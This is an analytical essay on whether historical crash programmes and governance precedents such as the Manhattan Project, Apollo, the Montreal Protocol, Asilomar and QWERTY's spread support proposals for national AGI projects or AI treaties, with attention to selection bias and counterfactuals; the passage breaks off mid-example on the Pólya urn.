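The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every mental task. The Commission, which advises Congress, wanted long contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the highest defence priority for their supplies. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said the Commission had largely left that to the executive branch, and brought up the space race and Apollo.

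Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo as the model because it was public and civilian. They argue that a secret military project would destroy public trust and concentrate power, and could provoke a race with China. They put the cost of each programme at about 0.4% of American GDP a year, or $100 billion today, but that was the share in the peak year, not the average.

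In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), that called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" to speed up science with AI. Members of his administration also compared it to Apollo (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*). People worried about AI also invoke the Manhattan Project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes spending several billion dollars on experimental models that companies have no commercial reason to train. In *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, Scott (2026) called in December for a Manhattan Project-scale response to AI's dangers.

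These proposals have different aims but share the inference that a state will reach a goal if it concentrates enough money and talent on it. To test this inference, we also need to examine the programmes that failed.

### Seven programmes that missed their goals

Presidents have drawn the same inference before. In January 1971 Richard Nixon asked Congress to turn the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" against cancer. In July 1979 Jimmy Carter proposed a corporation to make fuel from coal and shale, and said a similar one for synthetic rubber had helped win the Second World War.

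The table compares the two famous successes with seven other programmes. Costs are in the money of the time.

| Programme | Goal | Years | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Atomic bomb | 1942–45 | $2 billion | Two types of bomb by August 1945 |
| Apollo | People on the Moon by the end of 1969 | 1961–72 | $25 billion | Landed in July 1969 |
| German uranium project | Reactor and possibly a bomb | 1939–45 | About $2 million | No working reactor |
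| US nuclear-powered aircraft | Bomber with almost unlimited range | 1946–61 | $1 billion | No flight on nuclear power |
| Soviet Moon rocket (N1) | People on the Moon before the Americans | 1964–74 | 3.6 billion roubles, with its spacecraft | Four launches, all failures |
| War on Cancer | Cure for cancer | From 1971 | More than $100 billion | No general cure, but US death rate down by about a third from its 1991 peak |
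| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 | 1980–86 | Up to $88 billion planned, little of it spent | A few plants, far below the target |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | Computers that could reason and converse | 1982–92 | About $400 million | Working prototypes, very little commercial use |
| DARPA's Strategic Computing | Machine intelligence for military use | 1983–93 | $1 billion | Useful components, no general machine intelligence |

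In each case a national government set a technical goal that nobody had reached on that scale, and gave it an organisation or budget of its own. The seven additions are well-documented programmes that missed their main goal, so they were selected by outcome. The table can refute the claim that concentrated effort always works, but its two successes in nine don't show how often such programmes succeed. A fair list would include more successes, such as the Polaris submarine missile and the Human Genome Project, and also failures that hardly anyone has written about.

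Memory probably makes crash programmes look more successful than they are. If people remember 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, a true success rate of 25% will look like 75%.

The German bomb project fits poorly among failed crash programmes because it never became one. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard from the physicists that a bomb would take years, and kept the work small. The Americans did not know this, and fear of a German bomb drove their own project. Forty years later, fear of Japan's Fifth Generation helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, get money for Strategic Computing. In both cases the rival was much further from success than it seemed. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes AI as another race, so it would be worth finding out what the competitors are actually doing.

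### What the successes had in common

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, lists the conditions that made the bomb possible. Physicists had already worked out the main principles, the problem was clear, many of the world's experts had fled to the United States, money was almost unlimited, and the scientists were terrified of losing to Hitler. An essay in *Communications of the ACM* argues from Apollo that a fixed deadline makes sense only when existing technology can do the job, because nobody can schedule a scientific breakthrough. NASA chose the better-proven of two workable methods, although it was more expensive.

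These accounts suggest four features of a successful crash programme: known physics, a clear test of success, a single customer, and tolerance of waste. The absence of these features explains some of the failures well. Cancer is many diseases, and no single test could show that someone had cured it. The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing relied on ideas about machine reasoning that proved inadequate. The army would have taken an atomic bomb at almost any price, but the Synthetic Fuels Corporation depended on motorists and power companies, who didn't want its fuel once the price of oil collapsed.

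But the nuclear-powered aircraft and the Soviet Moon rocket both failed, even though the basic physics worked and the goal was clear. American engineers ran jet engines on the heat of a reactor in Idaho, and their goal was a first powered flight. They could not make shielding that protected the crew and was light enough for a useful bomber. In 1961 President Kennedy cancelled the programme and called the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft "still very remote". The Soviet rocket relied on the same physics as the American one and had the same goal.

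A defender of the four features could argue that the failed programmes lacked some of them. The air force shared control of the aircraft with the Atomic Energy Commission, so perhaps it did not have a single customer. Soviet engineers had no stand for firing the rocket's whole 30-engine first stage, so they tested it by launching it, which suggests too little tolerance of waste. Both explanations may be right. But the army also shared the Manhattan Project with scientists, contractors and the British, and few people would treat that as a flaw, because the bomb worked.

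With only two successes, an analyst can also easily find features that they share by chance. Suppose the analyst examines 20 features that have no effect on success, each present in half of all programmes. The probability that both successes have a given feature is ½ × ½ = ¼, so the analyst should expect them to share five. A better test is whether people named a feature before they knew the result, as some did with known science. When Congress was debating the War on Cancer, the biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to landing on the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Known science is therefore the most credible item on the list.

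AI is a partial exception. In 2019, Martin and Halina thought a crash programme would be risky because nobody understood the principles of intelligence. There is still no complete theory of intelligence, but heavy spending by competing companies has produced very fast progress. Their doubt that such a programme would have a clear endpoint has held up better, since experts still disagree about what would count as AGI.

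### The parts that nearly went wrong

Describing the Manhattan Project as "known physics" also makes its success sound more certain than it was. Nobody had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction until December 1942, months after the army took charge. German physicists knew much the same basic science and concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war. Wellerstein (2012), in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?*, argues that the odds of success were very low in 1942 and 1943, and that we overlook this because "we know how the story ends". Overlooking those odds because the project succeeded is an example of creeping determinism.

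The plutonium bomb shows how close the Manhattan Project came to achieving much less. Its designers first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another inside a gun barrel. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, found that plutonium from a reactor gave off far too many stray neutrons. These would have set off the chain reaction before the pieces had come together, and the bomb would have fizzled. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun in July, then reorganised itself around *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. A small group had been working on this method since 1943. Without implosion, the plutonium would have been useless as a weapon in 1945, and the United States would have had only enough uranium for one bomb that August.

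The uranium was late too. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope the bomb needed, and nobody knew which way of separating it would work, so the army paid for several. It built one plant that used magnets and another that forced uranium gas through fine barriers. In June 1944, when both were in trouble, it added a third method, which the navy had been developing. None of the three did the job alone, so engineers fed slightly enriched uranium from one plant into the next. If the army had insisted on choosing the best method in 1942, it would have saved money but probably wouldn't have had a uranium bomb before the war ended.

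Apollo had its own setbacks. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in their capsule during a ground test. NASA halted crewed flights for 20 months and found a flawed escape system, bad wiring and a cabin full of pure oxygen. Gene Kranz, a mission controller, told his team that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule". The Saturn V, the Moon rocket, shook violently and lost two engines on its second flight, in April 1968. That flight carried no crew, but NASA put three men on the next one and sent them round the Moon that December. If they had died, historians could now quote a long list of warnings, much as they do for *Challenger*.

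Luck was only part of why the programmes succeeded. Los Alamos had a second design because its leaders had allowed a few people to work on an unpromising one, and NASA found and fixed the faults in the capsule. The retellings leave out how much the programmes needed those second chances, and so make it seem that a plan and a large budget were enough.

### What the slogan leaves out

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that someone calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for anything from fusion power to nutritional supplements. The phrase was rare during the Cold War and spread after the Soviet Union fell. He argues that it now means little more than a large government investment, and that the real project differed from this in several ways.

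The Manhattan Project was secret, especially from Congress. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime science, told President Roosevelt that defending the funding request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous". Bush had guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, and as the figure rose to $2 billion, few people were in a position to object. Little of the money went to science. About 80% went to the factories that made uranium and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos.

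The project's purpose also changed. The scientists had wanted a deterrent against a German bomb, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, with Japan as the target. A group of scientists in Chicago tried to reopen the question of how to use the weapon, but the people in power did not take them seriously. The project's aim was therefore less clear than it now looks, because the original reason for the bomb had gone by the time it was built. The secrecy that prevented this discussion did not stop Soviet spies.

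As Wellerstein describes it, the Manhattan Project is a poor model for AI safety, where outside scrutiny is usually part of the aim. It is a more natural model for a secret race to AGI, which is what worries Chessen and Martell. They want an Apollo-style programme to spread AI through the economy, improve public services, explore neglected research and build up energy supplies, among other things. But the real Apollo had a single goal, which had little direct practical use. The essay in Communications of the ACM credits Apollo with helping to create a market for microchips, whose price fell from about $1,000 to about $20 each, but argues that a quarter of the money would have done more for technology if the National Science Foundation had spent it. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, cost less than a thousandth as much as Apollo and is closer to what Chessen and Martell seem to want.

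NASA has also tried to repeat Apollo. In 2004 President George W. Bush told it to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. Five years later, reviewers found the programme too short of money and too far behind schedule to be saved. People calling for a new Apollo seldom mention this programme, although it had the same agency, the same destination and technology that had improved for decades.

### Flyvbjerg's database of large projects

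No one has a full list of crash programmes, but there is a large dataset of ordinary big projects. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports on more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, including dams, railways, power stations and IT systems.

| Outcome | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| On or under budget | 47.9% |
| On or under budget and on time | 8.5% |
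| On or under budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |

Only one project in 200 met all three promises. Average cost overruns were 53% for defence projects, 60% for aerospace and 73% for IT. The Manhattan Project overran Bush's guess by 400%. Apollo cost about 25% more than the $20 billion that NASA's head, James Webb, had told politicians to expect. Its overrun was smaller partly because Webb had added a large margin to his engineers' figures.

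Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's earlier studies of transport projects exaggerated cost overruns by measuring them from rough early estimates instead of the contract price. They also complained that outsiders could not check the data. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the early estimate is the right starting point because officials use it to decide whether to build. Their argument is the stronger one for judging crash programmes, since Congress would have to vote on an AGI programme long before anyone could quote a firm price.

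The selection of projects is a harder problem. Flyvbjerg collected projects with usable records rather than sampling at random from a full list. He has argued that this makes the results look better than they should, because managers are more willing to share good figures than bad ones. That is plausible, but he also works as a consultant, and clients with troubled projects may be more likely to hire one, which could bias the sample the other way. Few organisations measure benefits after a project ends, so the 0.5% probably comes from a smaller and less typical group of projects than the budget figure.

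The database is also a poor reference class for the main question, which is how often a state reaches a technical goal that nobody has reached before. A dam that costs twice its budget can still work as intended, whereas the nuclear-powered aircraft never flew. Flyvbjerg's figures are, however, good grounds for doubting any promised price or date for AGI.

### The case for the two successes as existence proofs

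Defenders of the analogy can reply that they never claimed a success rate. *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development* (Valverde, 2024) quotes one argument for the Commission's proposal that starts from what the Manhattan Project "demonstrated". On this reading, the bomb and the Moon landing show that a democracy can spend 0.4% of its GDP on a technical goal and reach it within a few years. The failures do not refute that, nor does the fact that people chose the two cases for their fame.

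The table also partly supports the defenders. Germany had excellent physicists but spent about a thousandth of what the Americans did, and did not get a working reactor. The Soviet Moon programme started late and skimped on testing. These cases suggest that commitment matters a great deal, although the United States also had the advantage that its factories were not being bombed. The nuclear-powered aircraft and the War on Cancer show that commitment is not enough.

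The Manhattan Project and Apollo show that government crash programmes can succeed. That does little to help Congress decide whether to start one for AGI, because private companies are already spending enormous sums on AI, whereas the Manhattan Project paid for something that no company would have built in wartime. To justify a national AGI programme, its supporters need to show what it would add, such as safety research or security against theft, and the two earlier programmes provide little evidence about that.

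They also need to show that the programme shares the features that made the precedent work. Li (2025), in *America’s Genesis Mission*, argues that the Manhattan Project's method of concentrating resources on one breakthrough does not suit AI, and that Genesis faces cuts to research budgets, a strained power grid and partners with conflicting interests. Li works for a Chinese research institute with a stake in the rivalry, but Trump's order supports part of the argument. It calls for at least 20 challenges instead of one goal, and makes the work dependent on funding from Congress.

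By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that the larger awards that month totalled $159 million. Matching the Manhattan Project would take $100 billion a year, about 600 times as much. The mission has other resources, including the national laboratories' supercomputers, but the gap is still very large. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to answer reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for it.

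Spreading money over hundreds of projects may well be sensible, since some can fail without harming the rest. But it is closer to how governments normally fund science than to a crash programme, so the Manhattan Project's success is weak evidence that it will work. The official aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Productivity could mean papers, patents, discoveries or something else. Unless the department chooses a measure and records its current level, officials in 2035 will be able to pick any measure that has doubled.

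## The Montreal Protocol and learning from governance successes alone

People who want governments to restrain AI cite the Montreal Protocol as their favourite example of success. In this 1987 treaty, countries agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* reports that production of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by 98%.

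### How the ozone treaty worked

Two chemists suggested in 1974 that CFCs could break down ozone, and in 1985 scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, known as the "ozone hole". The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998. Members kept meeting to review the evidence, and in 1990 and 1992 they agreed to ban CFCs completely and to cover more substances.

Jehn (2026) gives the usual reasons for the Montreal Protocol's success. The science became hard to dispute. Only a few countries and companies made the chemicals, and the largest producers, such as DuPont, supported a phase-out once they had substitutes to sell. Members restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them, which made staying out expensive. From 1990, a fund also helped poorer countries pay for the phase-out.

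Some writing on AI governance treats these features as a model to follow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for developing countries as the conditions that made the treaty work, and suggests that AI governance could benefit from similar approaches. Other writers claim less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, cites precedents for its articles but explains that a precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* names the Montreal Protocol as a precedent but warns against concluding that a superintelligence treaty would be routine.

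The cautious writers cite the treaty only to show that governance can succeed. A list of conditions for success is a claim about causes, and one success is poor evidence for it.

### Geddes and the countries that grew fast

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how badly this kind of explanation can go wrong. Political scientists who wanted to know why a few developing countries had grown so quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and trade unions, so the political scientists concluded that this control helped growth. The theory was plausible, since cheap and obedient workers might attract foreign investors.

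Geddes used US State Department reports on human rights to score labour repression in developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular strikes) to 4 (banned or fully controlled unions, or severe violence against workers). She compared these scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. In East Asia, labour repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across a much wider set of developing countries it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Repression was as common in slow-growing countries as in fast-growing ones.

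The East Asian result is the more instructive of the two because a specialist on the region could get it without choosing any country for its growth. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region still meant choosing mostly fast-growing economies.

Geddes repeated the test on countries at least as advanced as South Korea, because defenders of the theory could say that it applied only to countries that had already begun to industrialise. She again found no straight-line relationship. She does not claim to have disproved the theory, since she did not control for anything else that affects growth. Her scores also came from reports on 1980 and 1988, near or after the end of the period she was explaining. The test does show that the five famous cases were never good evidence for the theory.

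Geddes also re-examined Theda Skocpol's account of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, in which foreign military pressure helped set off each crisis. Geddes found eight serious military defeats in Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol considered necessary for revolution. Only one, Bolivia's in 1935, led to a revolution within 20 years.

### The missing column

Suppose governments have tried 110 times to control a dangerous technology and succeeded ten times. In nine of the ten successes, the technology had few producers. The table shows two possibilities for the 100 failures.

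| | Successes | Failures, if few producers helps | Failures, if it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Many producers | 1 | 90 | 10 |

If the first set of failures is the true one, governments succeeded in 9 of 19 attempts (47%) when there were few producers and in 1 of 91 (1%) when there were many. If the second set is true, they succeeded in 9 of 99 and 1 of 11, which is 9% in both cases. Having few producers would then be common among successes and failures alike, as having a treaty text in several languages might be. Someone who studies only the successes sees 9 with few producers and 1 with many under either set, so they cannot tell which set is true. Similarly, nobody could see the effect of cold in the *Challenger* case by looking only at the flights with damaged O-rings.

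Studying only failures leaves no successes to compare them with. An article in Tech Policy Press, for example, draws lessons for AI summits from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that the United States never ratified. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, does better by comparing how countries can leave eight agreements with very different histories, including the Montreal Protocol and the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan abandoned in the 1930s. None of the eight sets out conditions under which the whole treaty would end, and Finke thinks an AI agreement should.

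Real cases can fill all four cells for one of Montreal's features, penalties for countries that break the rules or stay out.

| | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Montreal Protocol | Baruch Plan |
| No penalties | Helsinki Protocol on sulphur | Biological Weapons Convention |

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shared several of Montreal's other advantages. Nobody doubted that germs could kill, few countries had large programmes, and armed forces had plenty of other weapons. But the convention had no inspectors, and complaints went to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

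The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under an international authority and punished violators, with no country able to veto the penalties. Only one country was producing the bomb at the time, but the Soviet Union still rejected the plan, partly because of the penalties. Jehn describes a general dilemma in which strict enforcement makes countries less willing to join. The Montreal Protocol's members overcame it because countries outside the treaty needed their chemicals and markets.

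Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European countries and Canada promised to cut sulphur pollution and faced no penalty if they failed. Early evaluations found that it had no effect, but a newer analysis published by the London School of Economics credits it and two similar agreements with sizeable reductions.

The four hand-picked cases show that penalties are neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but they can't show how much penalties help.

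Methyl bromide, a poison that farmers used to sterilise soil, allows a closer comparison because it came under the same treaty as CFCs, with the same fund and the same kind of trade rules. American farmers lobbied for exemptions, and negotiators agreed to allow them wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". The exemptions delayed the phase-out by years, although research had indicated that growers could replace the chemical fairly easily. The success with CFCs therefore depended on the industry's attitude as well as on good treaty design.

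### Features that arrived after the signatures

Even Montreal's features are harder to identify than the usual list suggests. DeSombre points out that negotiations began when both the harm to the ozone layer and the cost of preventing it were uncertain. Scientists did not firmly attribute the ozone hole to CFCs until March 1988, six months after the signing. A scientific assessment by the UN Environment Programme lists four major findings since the signing that strengthened the case against the chemicals. Writers who credit the treaty to a clear scientific consensus are partly describing what people knew later, which is a form of hindsight bias.

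The substitutes for CFCs also came largely after the Protocol was signed in 1987. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, compared 14 molecules that experts considered the best replacements for CFCs with molecules that had similar industrial uses but were unrelated to ozone. Before 1987, few patents mentioned the replacements and the number was not rising. After the signing, patents on them increased by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

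After the treaty made substitutes valuable, the number of patents on them rose gradually. Dugoua argues that it would have jumped if companies had already had substitutes and were keeping them secret, as sceptics have suggested. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to find out whether they were toxic and adapt them to many different uses.

Her data are less useful for separating the treaty's effect from that of the science. The increase in patents became statistically significant only in 1989, after scientists had tied the ozone hole to CFCs, and that news alone could have led companies to expect a ban. Dugoua checked whether worried consumers were responsible and found that patents rose about as much for molecules that consumer products did not use. That does not rule out the possibility that companies were responding to fear of future laws. Still, the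 "available substitutes" were probably in part a result of the treaty, so AI negotiators who wait for an alternative technology before they sign anything may be waiting for something that an agreement would help produce.

### Pooling the evaluations of treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, used a systematic search instead of hand-picked cases. Hoffman describes the work in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 studies that allowed it.

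Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security mostly did not, and some may have done harm. Of the four design features compared, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only one that made a detectable difference; the others were procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency.

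This compares treaties with and without enforcement, so it is better evidence for Montreal's trade penalties than Montreal's own success is. It is also discouraging for the scenario in Finke's paper, which deliberately assumes that countries would keep an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations. But governments may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already mean to keep, in which case enforcement would be a sign of commitment as well as a cause of success.

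The headline result has weaknesses too. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, told Nautilus that the analysis covered 53 treaties. That is about one in 4,700 of the more than 250,000 treaties in the world, and researchers had chosen which ones to evaluate. The paper's abstract calls the 82 studies "higher-quality", but Poirier said they were the ones that reported their results in enough detail.

Pooling old studies also preserves their mistakes. Anyone who pooled the early evaluations of the Helsinki Protocol would have counted it as a failure, but the newer analysis suggests it was a success. A weak study can easily miss a real effect, so a finding of "no measurable progress" does not always mean the treaty did nothing.

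Selection also affects nearly all research on treaties. As an anonymous referee of Böhmelt's *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* points out, countries choose which environmental treaties to join, and negotiators set targets that members can reach. A country that was going to cut pollution anyway then looks like a success for the treaty. This bias makes environmental treaties look more effective than they are, so it cannot explain Hoffman's poor results for them. Human rights treaties could look less effective than they are, if governments with bad records sign them to improve their image.

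Even a random sample of treaties would leave out negotiations that failed to produce one. Laurens cites an estimate of about 3,600 international environmental agreements. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes the UN negotiations on plastic pollution that collapsed in August 2025, which are not in that count. A count of arms treaties would likewise omit the Baruch Plan. Geddes warned about samples of this kind. If every state that failed to adopt some military invention was conquered, all the surviving states will have it, and a random sample of them can't show whether it mattered.

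### What successes alone can teach

Geddes wanted researchers to keep studying successes, which she thought ideal for working out how something happened and for suggesting causes to test elsewhere. Her critics defend such studies more strongly. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accept that selection bias is a real danger in case studies but argue that misunderstandings sometimes stall the debate about it. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, point out that people who study one case usually have others in mind. Jehn, for instance, explains Montreal by constantly comparing it with climate talks.

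Researchers can also use successes alone to test whether a condition is *necessary*. The claim that no treaty succeeds without a scientific consensus applies only to successes, so a single success without a consensus would refute it. The Montreal Protocol is close to such a case, because its members signed before the science was settled. Confirming the claim would take many more cases. If ten out of ten successful treaties had some feature, up to 26% of all successful treaties could still lack it, by the method used earlier to bound the risk of nuclear war. A necessary condition may also be trivial, such as having a written text.

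Another defence is that researchers can trace causes within a single case by working out what else should be true if an explanation is right, then checking whether it is. Dugoua did this when she looked for the burst of patents predicted by the secret-substitutes theory and did not find it. Although the evidence came from only one treaty, it could have supported the theory instead.

Some successes are more informative than others. Suppose that trade penalties, if they work, raise the chance of success from 10% to 60% in a hard case and from 80% to 95% in an easy one. A success in the hard case makes the odds that penalties work six times higher. A success in the easy case is weak evidence, since it makes those odds only about 1.2 times higher.

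People disagree about how hard the problem Montreal addressed was. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Dlal calls it "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and a misleading guide to AI, because the industry was concentrated and substitution was simple. Someone replied that AI is also concentrated in a handful of companies. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls that during the talks few observers thought governments could agree on strong controls. He had reason to stress how hard the job was, but Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, all major producers, did oppose regulation at first.

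The Montreal Protocol was probably harder to achieve than it looks now, but easier than a similar agreement on AI would be. CFCs were one product among many for the companies that made them. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has no other business to fall back on and no available substitute for advanced AI.

### Asilomar and the choice of a standard

People at least agree on what success means for the ozone layer, but they don't for the Asilomar conference of February 1975, another favourite precedent in AI circles. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI, met at the same Californian conference centre and named its principles after it.

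The original meeting was about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists, headed by Paul Berg, had asked colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people, mostly scientists, came to Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years.

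If the aim of Asilomar was to prevent an accident, its record is excellent, since nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA. But most biologists soon decided that the danger had been much smaller than they had feared. If they were right, the laboratories would have been safe without the precautions, and the clean record is little evidence that Asilomar prevented accidents, just as the lack of major computer failures in January 2000 is little evidence that Y2K repairs prevented them.

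Many of the scientists also wanted to keep control of their own research, and they mostly did. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none, although the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976. Admirers consider this responsible self-government, but critics see an industry writing its own rules before anyone else could, which they would not call a success if AI companies did it.

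The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The narrow agenda probably helped them reach agreement in less than four days. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building up a weapons programme that aimed to make germs more dangerous using the new genetics.

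## The QWERTY keyboard and testing whether an outcome was inevitable

How much credit the Montreal Protocol deserves depends on what would have happened without it. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if some earlier condition had been different. Nobody can test one directly, because history happens only once, but some have much better evidence than others. Since 1985 economists have argued about whether people would now type on a different keyboard if a few events in the nineteenth century had gone differently, a counterfactual that is unusually well documented.

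### Why typists use QWERTY

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Each key swung a metal typebar up against the paper, and neighbouring typebars tended to jam when their keys were struck in quick succession. Sholes began with an alphabetical keyboard and spent years rearranging it. In 1873 his partner James Densmore persuaded Remington, an arms maker, to manufacture the machine. By then the keyboard had almost the layout we use today, called QWERTY after its first six letters.

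*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that QWERTY won through early accidents. The United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rivals soon sold typewriters that avoided the jamming problem. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. But touch typing developed on Remington's QWERTY machines. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Changing the machines cost less than retraining the typists, so between 1895 and 1905 the main rivals began to offer QWERTY too. David describes this as standardization "on the wrong system". His evidence is a layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. In US Navy experiments, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

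The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reply that there is "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article in Reason, repeats the argument and describes how they tracked down the Navy's report. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak and improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75%. Another 18 trained on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the researchers used single tests to measure the Dvorak group's gain, and for the QWERTY group they averaged the first four tests and the last four, which hid some of the progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests nearly halved the QWERTY group's measured gain. They also report that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, ran the experiment himself.

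In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, ran its own test. Ten typists trained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took more than 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the government decided to keep QWERTY just a few months after announcing the experiment. The sample was small, and Dvorak's supporters have accused the lead researcher of bias, but the test was better designed than the Navy's.

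Neil Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, studied how well QWERTY suited Sholes's machine, whose 44 typebars hung in a ring. Numbers and punctuation marks separated some of the 26 letters, but others had to be neighbours. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, searched Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* for pairs of letters with neighbouring typebars, which were the most likely to jam. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, repeated the search with Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and an 1896 Remington. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add a figure for Dvorak's layout, using the Twain book.

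| Layout | Risky pairs in Twain | Risky pairs in Dickens |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 146 | 158 |
| Dvorak | 2,358 | 5,099 |
| Alphabetical | 5,599 | 9,649 |

Someone typing Twain's book on a QWERTY keyboard would have hit a risky pair of letters only about once every 1,000 words. Kay titled another 2013 article *Rerun the tape of history and QWERTY always wins*.

But two years earlier, Kay had described the same Twain search as strong support for David, because it showed that QWERTY solved a problem that no longer exists. Both readings are defensible, because Kay's counts help explain why QWERTY did well while typebars jammed, and David was asking why it survived after the jamming stopped.

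### Arthur's adopters and the Pólya urn

David's argument draws on a model by the economist Brian Arthur. Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time. Half of the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also values a technology more if other people already use it. Suppose that customers give their favourite 10 points and the other one 7, and add a point for each existing user. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if

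7 + *n*A > 10 + *n*B,

where *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of existing users. This happens as soon as A is four users ahead. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Economists call this *lock-in*. On average it takes just 16 customers, and the order in which they happen to arrive determines the winner.

Merit still counts in this model. If 60% of customers prefer A, it wins about 84% of reruns. But if B starts with two users, A's chance of winning falls to about 58%. Once A is 100 users ahead, two extra users for B would not change the outcome.

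A simpler model, the *Pólya urn*, shows how a stable outcome can be random. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, then returns it with another of the same colour. They repeat this many times. Here are two possible runs.

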